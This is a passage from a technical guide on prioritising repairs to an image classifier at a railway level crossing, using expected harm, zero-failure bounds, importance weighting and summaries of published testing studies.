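Small changes in common conditions are also the hardest to detect. Suppose the new model gets 0.5% of clear-day images wrong where the old one was right, and 0.3% right where the old one was wrong. The team needs about 8,000 images before the difference of 0.2 points is twice its standard error. In fog, with 7% newly wrong and 3% newly right, about 250 images are enough. A retest with equal numbers of images in each condition would therefore be least sensitive on clear days, where the railway has the most photographs and can most easily add more.

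If the overall error rate rises, the team can keep the old model, try again with a broader mix of training images, or, if noisy nights can be recognised reliably, use the new model only on those nights. The team decides separately which failure to work on next.

The table also contains only conditions that somebody thought of. Yin and colleagues found frequencies at which even AutoAugment had made the network worse, and they urge researchers to look for blind spots that their own methods create. The wave-pattern test needs no new photographs or labels, so the railway could run it before and after every repair. If the model has become more sensitive to broad, gradual changes in brightness, the team should take more photographs in fog and low sun before installing the new version.

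## Ranking failure modes under a limited budget

After a retest, the railway's engineers know whether one repair helped, but they will usually have found more failure modes than they can repair. To choose which to repair next, they need to estimate how much harm each one causes and how much of that harm a repair would remove.

### Expected harm and repair priority

The expected harm from a failure mode $c$ is

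$$H_c=p_c\,e_c\,s_c$$

where $p_c$ is its exposure, $e_c$ the model's failure rate in that condition and $s_c$ the severity of one failure. In this invented example, missing a person has a severity of 100, and exposure is the share of all images that show a person in the given condition.

| Failure mode | Exposure | Failure rate | Severity | Expected harm per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at dusk | 2% | 5% | 100 | 0.1 |
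| Heavy fog | 0.5% | 30% | 100 | 0.15 |
| Checkerboard overlay | 0.001% | 90% | 100 | 0.0009 |

A harm of 0.1 per image means one missed person in every 1,000 images. The checkerboard, which a faulty video decoder might produce, has by far the highest failure rate but by far the lowest expected harm.

Fog causes the most harm, but that doesn't make it the best thing to repair. If a repair removes a share $r_c$ of the harm and takes $t_c$ weeks of work, its priority is

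$$\frac{r_c\,H_c}{t_c}$$

Suppose a two-week repair removes 60% of the dusk harm, and a three-week repair removes 20% of the fog harm. The dusk repair removes 0.06 of harm, or 0.03 per week, and the fog repair removes 0.03, or 0.01 per week, so the team should start with dusk. Even a perfect repair for the checkerboard would have to take little more than an hour to be as worthwhile as the dusk repair.

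The share that a repair will remove is often the least certain number, because the team has to guess it before making the repair. If the fog repair removed 60% instead of 20%, it would tie with the dusk repair. A short pilot, such as retraining on a few hundred foggy images, can make the guess more precise. The team should also subtract any harm that a retest finds in other conditions.

The team should recalculate the priorities after every repair. The first dusk repair leaves a harm of 0.04. If another two weeks of work would remove 60% of that, the second dusk repair would remove 0.012 per week and still come before fog.

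Ranking repairs by harm removed per week can go wrong when the budget is small and a repair can't be done in part. With only three weeks available, a three-week repair that removes 0.08 is better than the two-week dusk repair because it removes more harm in total, although slightly less per week. If the list is short, the team can compare every combination of repairs that fits the budget.

### When exposure is uncertain by a factor of ten

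A railway might know its failure rates fairly well from tests but have only a vague idea of its exposures. The next table shows how the ranking changes if an exposure is ten times higher or lower than the team thought.

| Exposure | Dusk: harm removed per week | Fog: harm removed per week | Repair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.03 | 0.01 | Dusk |
| Dusk ten times rarer | 0.003 | 0.01 | Fog |
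| Fog ten times more common | 0.03 | 0.1 | Fog |
| Both ten times rarer | 0.003 | 0.001 | Dusk |

Dusk comes first as long as its exposure is more than one and a third times that of fog. The estimated ratio is four, so the order changes if that estimate is more than three times too high. An uncertainty of a factor of ten is therefore too large for this decision, but the team only needs a better estimate of the ratio. Sun tables, visibility records and a count of pedestrians at dusk might provide one in a day or two, which is worth doing before a repair that takes weeks.

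The checkerboard hardly needs this attention. Even if it were ten times more common and a perfect repair took one week, the repair would remove 0.009 per week, slightly less than the fog repair. The checkerboard repair would rank first only if the team had also overestimated the fog repair by more than about a tenth and the dusk repair by more than a factor of three.

Exposures also go out of date. Zhao and colleagues point out that the mix of inputs may change after deployment, so an operational profile from the year of installation may no longer suit a crossing after a school opens beside it.

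### What zero failures means

Many conditions on the list will have no recorded failures, but entering their failure rate as zero would be a mistake. If the true rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After $n$ cases without a failure, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The approximation is good when $n$ is more than about 30.

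Even if the model finds all 300 people in a test in clear daylight, its failure rate could still be 1%. With an exposure of 10%, the expected harm could be as high as 0.1, the same as for people at dusk. The team would need 3,000 cases without a miss to reduce this limit to 0.01. So a common condition with no known failures can deserve more testing than a rare condition with a dramatic failure.

The same bound applies to exposure. To show that checkerboards appear in fewer than 0.001% of images, the team would need about 300,000 independent images without one. Consecutive frames of the same pedestrian don't count as independent. The bound also holds only for the kind of images the team sampled, so 300 successes with adults in daylight give no bound on the failure rate for children at night.

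### Weighting the results of a biased search

Teams often have plenty of results from tests that deliberately concentrated on difficult images. If they know how likely the test was to select each image, they can still estimate the failure rate in use. For $n$ images drawn from the test-case distribution $q$, the estimate for the operating distribution $p$ is

$$\hat R_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

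Statisticians call this importance weighting. An image that the test selects ten times as often as it occurs in use counts one tenth. In an invented example, low sun accounts for 5% of use, but the team took half of its 1,000 test images in low sun:

| Images | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 100 of 500 | 10 |
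| All others | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 5 of 500 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 105 of 1,000 | 19.5 |

The raw failure rate is 10.5%, and the weighted one is 1.95%.

Weighting becomes unreliable when a few weights are very large. A rough measure of this is the effective number of cases, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$. It is about 550 in the example. If the team had taken 990 images in low sun and only ten in other conditions, each of those ten would have a weight of 95, and the effective number of cases would be 11. One more failure among the ten would raise the estimated failure rate by 9.5 percentage points.

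Weighting also fails if $q$ is unknown. This is usually the case after an optimiser has searched for failures, because it chooses each candidate based on how the model responded to earlier ones. The team then needs a separate random sample. Any error in $p$ also affects the result. If low sun actually makes up 10% of use, the failure rate in the example is 2.9%.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, showed that a sensible-looking choice of $q$ can make an accuracy estimate less precise than simple random sampling would. They sorted handwritten digits by the model's confidence and divided them into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%. They took 20%, 40% and 40% of their test images from these groups and weighted the results accordingly. For well-trained models, the variance of the estimated accuracy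 was only 20–38% of that with simple random sampling. For models trained on data with the labels of two digits swapped, such as 8 and 0, it was about three to four times that with simple random sampling.

A short calculation explains the increase. The most confident group has 80% of the weight but only 20% of the test images. If all three groups have the same failure rate, the variance relative to random sampling is

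$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.4}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.4}=3.25$$

Concentrating labeling on low-confidence images saves labels only if the model makes most of its mistakes on those images. A team testing a model in new surroundings can't assume this.

### Adding up regions of input space

The conditions in the examples so far are broad, and failure rates can vary a lot within "fog" or "dusk". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of possible inputs into many small cells. If $p_i$ is the share of use that falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

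$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the sum of the expected harms with every severity set to 1. Zhao and colleagues estimate $p_i$ from how densely the available data lie around the cell, and $\lambda_i$ by testing random points inside it. Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct label. For this, they rely on earlier evidence that images of different classes are always some minimum distance apart.

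In the first test of this method, a model predicted the class of points in a square. The square was divided into 62,500 cells, 250 along each side. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%. Weighting each rate by the share of inputs in its cell gave 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

Photographs have too many dimensions to divide the space of possible images into cells directly. Even for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, dividing the range of each pixel value into 250 parts would give about $10^{7366}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each picture to 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and tested the 23,000 most common ones. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 43 hours of computing. The estimated failure rate was higher than on the ordinary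 test set (23.4% versus 8.5%) because the method also counts errors on slightly altered copies of the images.

One suggestion is to test enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assume that the model always fails in the rest. This assumption is safe, but it adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, so a railway could not use the result to show a rate below 0.1%.

The labels are a bigger problem. Most cells contain no labelled image, so Zhao and colleagues give each of these cells the label that the model predicts most often there. If the model confidently mistakes every wheelchair in an unlabelled cell for a pushchair, the method records no failures in that cell. They acknowledge that relying on the model's predictions is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly, and suggest having people label such regions, but someone has to find those regions first.

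Dong and colleagues reduce computing time by testing a random selection of small regions around collected images and weighting each result by the estimated density of use. They treat errors in these weights as negligible, which would be hard to defend for a railway whose fog exposure is uncertain by a factor of ten. Weighting by density also counts the frequency of common regions twice if the collected images are already a random sample from use, because those regions then appear more often in the selection. A plain average would be correct in that case.

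For now, the sum is more useful for organising the work than for certifying a camera. A team can apply it to a few dozen conditions that people can recognise and label, and report what share of actual use those conditions cover.

### Choosing a small representative sample

Collecting images from the crossing is cheap, but people have to label them, and some labels are expensive. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that may need a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows cancer. They looked for a way to estimate a model's accuracy on a large set of unlabelled images by labelling only a few.

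Their method uses the model's last hidden layer, whose outputs summarise what the network has detected in an image. They divide each neuron's output range into 20 sections and count how many images in the whole collection fall in each. They start with a sample of 30 random images, then draw 300 random groups of five and add the group that brings the sample's counts closest to those of the whole collection. They repeat this step until the labelling budget is used up, then estimate accuracy as the plain average over the sample.

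Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments with networks that read digits, steer a car or classify ImageNet photographs. The method's estimates had between 38% and 71% of the variance of estimates from random sampling, so it typically needs about half as many labels for the same precision. It also worked for the models trained on swapped labels, where sampling by confidence had failed. With 180 labelled photographs, the standard deviation of the estimated ImageNet accuracy was a little over 2 percentage points. The reduction in labels was smallest, about 30%, for a digit-reading network that was already 98.7% accurate.

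This method works well for measuring overall accuracy but poorly for finding rare failures. If heavy fog occurs in 0.5% of images, a representative sample of 180 will contain about one foggy image. The railway could still use the method within each condition, for example to choose which 100 of 5,000 foggy images to label.

### Looking for images that are both common and fragile

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, apply something like exposure times failure rate to individual images. They want to find adversarial examples near images that the model will often encounter, so they score each possible starting image in three steps:

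1. Compress the image and estimate how densely the training images lie around it. This stands for how common it is.
2. Estimate how fragile the model's answer is, for example from how close its output is to the output for an image of another class. This takes far less computation than actually attacking the image.
3. Put both numbers on the same scale and multiply them.

They start their search from the images with the highest products. On CIFAR-10, these images lay in regions about 12 times as dense as those of randomly chosen images. Two established methods that look only for images the model is likely to misclassify chose more unusual images, from regions about half as dense as those of random ones.

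Selecting the starting images also raised the success rate of a standard gradient attack on handwritten digits, from 42% with random images to 79%. However, choosing the highest-scoring images can produce many versions of the same weakness, so a team should limit how many it takes from each condition.

Huang and colleagues then retrained models on the adversarial examples they had found. The table shows the results for house numbers. The original model read 94.9% of ordinary images correctly and none of the adversarial examples in the test.

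| Source of the training examples | Adversarial examples read correctly, after 500 | Ordinary images, after 500 | Adversarial examples read correctly, after 50,000 | Ordinary images, after 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 51.2% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 80.6% |
| Standard gradient attack | 46.4% | 93.3% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Search for high coverage of the network | 16.2% | 94.1% | 56.6% | 76.4% |

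The retraining method gives the best results against adversarial examples, but the comparison favours it because its training and test examples come from the same kind of search. The bigger problem is that retraining on 50,000 examples raises the model's error rate on ordinary house numbers from 5.1% to 19.4%. Retraining on that many examples reduces total failures only if inputs like the adversarial examples make up more than about 13.5% of use. With 500 examples, the threshold is about 2%, so the smaller set is the better choice for nearly any real camera.

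Huang and colleagues also assume that the training data represent future use. A model trained on web photographs would be a poor guide to which images are common at the railway's crossing. The team can instead estimate density from its own camera's recordings, which don't need labels.

### Choosing which images to test physically

Physical trials are usually the most expensive part of a test, so choosing them well can save the most money. The best evidence on how to choose them comes from the September 2026 study by Wei and colleagues, which used the ImageNet-ES collections to test 44 classifiers on photographs recaptured from screens and prints.

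They applied nine types of corruption at two strengths to each original photograph and recorded the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class for each of the 18 copies. The photograph's score is the average of these probabilities, and a low score means high risk. They compared the ranking by this score with one based on the classifier's confidence on the original photograph. They classified the 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions as mild if average accuracy was at least 40%, severe from 20% to 40%, and extreme below 20%.

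| Recaptured photographs | Share of images tested | Failures found with corrupted copies | Failures found with confidence | Most that any ranking could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mild | 10% | 49% | 41% | 75% |
| Screen, mild | 20% | 67% | 58% | 88% |
| Print, mild | 10% | 26% | 21% | 37% |
| Print, mild | 20% | 45% | 36% | 64% |
| Screen, severe | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% |
| Print, severe | 20% | 27% | 25% | 34% |
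| Screen, extreme | 20% | 21% | 21% | 22% |
| Print, extreme | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |

The last column is below 100% because a small share of the images can't contain all the failures when failures are common. On mild prints, for example, 36% of images failed on average. The ranking found 45% of all failures on mild prints and 67% on mild screens, but these were 74% and 76% of what was possible, so it worked about equally well on both.

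In severe and extreme conditions, the ranking was hardly better than choosing images at random. This matters little because a team whose model fails on most images doesn't need help finding failures and should improve the camera or the lighting first.

Wei and colleagues also tested a ranking that averaged over 18 geometric and brightness changes. It found 60% of failures on mild screens and 37% on mild prints, scarcely more than confidence alone, so the corruptions' improvement over confidence does not come merely from running the classifier on 18 altered copies. The corruptions differed from the other changes in both strength and type, and the study doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

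A simpler score, the number of the 18 copies that the classifier still gets right, works nearly as well. It finds 65% of failures on mild screens and 44% on mild prints. A railway whose supplier doesn't disclose probabilities could use this score.

Suppose the railway has 500 photographs that its model gets right and can restage 100 of them in difficult light, and that the model would fail on one in six if all 500 were restaged. At the mild-screen rates, ranking by corrupted copies would find about 56 of the 83 failures, ranking by confidence 48, and random choice 17. Using corrupted copies takes 9,000 extra runs of the model, which is trivial work compared with restaging 100 scenes. Because the ranked scenes are chosen to find failures, the share that fail is not a failure rate in use, so the team should set aside some trials for randomly chosen scenes.

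Wei and colleagues first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it. When they repeated the comparison on the other half of their collection, the advantage over confidence remained. People had not yet checked whether the objects in the recaptured photographs were still recognisable, so some of the failures may be invalid. All the photographs came from two laboratory collections, so the railway should try the ranking on a few dozen of its own scenes before relying on it.

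### Rare catastrophes

Critics of ranking by frequency can point to a coach stalled on the track with 50 people aboard. Suppose such a coach appears in one image in a million and the model misses it 90% of the time. If missing one person has a severity of 100, the expected harm is 0.0045, less than a twentieth of the figure for dusk.

The team can rate such an accident as more severe than 50 separate deaths. A severity of 100,000 would raise its expected harm to 0.09, almost as high as that of dusk. But its priority would then depend on a factor of 20 that no test can determine, multiplied by an exposure that nobody can measure well. Showing that stalled coaches appear in fewer than one image in a million would take three million independent images.

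A separate requirement is better for such cases. The railway could require the model to detect a stalled coach at least 99% of the time, regardless of where missed coaches rank among the failure modes. The team can test this by parking a coach on a closed crossing instead of waiting for a real breakdown. By the $3/n$ bound, 300 independent trials without a miss would be enough.

Li and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the usual reasons for looking for rare bugs, including the need for high reliability, don't apply to neural networks because developers expect these models to get a small share of inputs wrong. That is reasonable for a photo-sorting app, but developers of a model used at a level crossing would still have to decide which errors are tolerable.

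### Harm to small groups

If wheelchair users appear in 0.05% of images and the model misses 20% of them, the expected harm is 0.01, a tenth of the figure for people at dusk. Yet the model is four times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as a pedestrian at dusk, and the wheelchair user faces that risk at every crossing. Ranking by total harm can leave a small group in danger indefinitely, because more common problems will always come first.

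Exposure can also understate the problem. People who find a crossing dangerous may avoid it, so the camera records few of them. If the railway treats the low count as evidence that the failure matters little, it will leave the failure unfixed, and these people will keep avoiding the crossing.

The remedy is to report the risk per crossing for each group, without multiplying by exposure, and to set a maximum for it. The team repairs any failure mode above the maximum first and ranks the rest by expected harm. This order leads to more total harm than ranking every failure mode by expected harm. For example, if reducing the wheelchair failure rate takes two weeks, the dusk repair starts two weeks later. The railway should make that choice openly.

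### Attackers who choose the rare case

An attacker who learns about the checkerboard can display one whenever a train is due, so the pattern's 0.001% exposure in ordinary use is irrelevant.

For attacks, the team should replace exposure with the expected number of attempts per year and the failure rate with the chance that an attempt succeeds. Both numbers will be guesses, but the team can still compare attacks by the access and effort they require. If an attacker could cover the lens instead, repairing the checkerboard weakness would prevent almost no harm, and an alarm that stops trains when something blocks the camera's view would be worth more.

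### Failures that nobody has listed

A team can't calculate the expected harm of a failure mode it hasn't thought of. If it ranks failure modes by expected harm, it will therefore tend to spend its whole budget on known problems and learn nothing about the others.

Unlisted failures can matter as much as those at the top of the list. Suppose people review 3,000 independent, randomly chosen images from the crossing and find no failure outside the listed conditions. By the $3/n$ bound, such failures could still occur in up to 0.1% of images. If each failure is a missed person, the expected harm could be as high as 0.1, the same as for people at dusk.

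The railway should therefore reserve part of its budget for open-ended search, regardless of the ranking. No established figure exists for this share, but 20% would be a reasonable start. Part of the money should pay people to review random recordings, which will reveal common failures that the team overlooked. The rest can fund searches for rarer failures using incident reports, web photographs or unfamiliar distortions.

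When a search finds a new failure mode, the team estimates its exposure and severity, adds it to the table and ranks it with the others. If the search keeps finding failure modes that rank above repairs already scheduled, the reserve is too small. If several rounds find nothing important, the team can reduce the reserve, but should keep some of it for as long as the camera is in use, because new vehicles, clothing and roadworks will keep changing what appears on the track.
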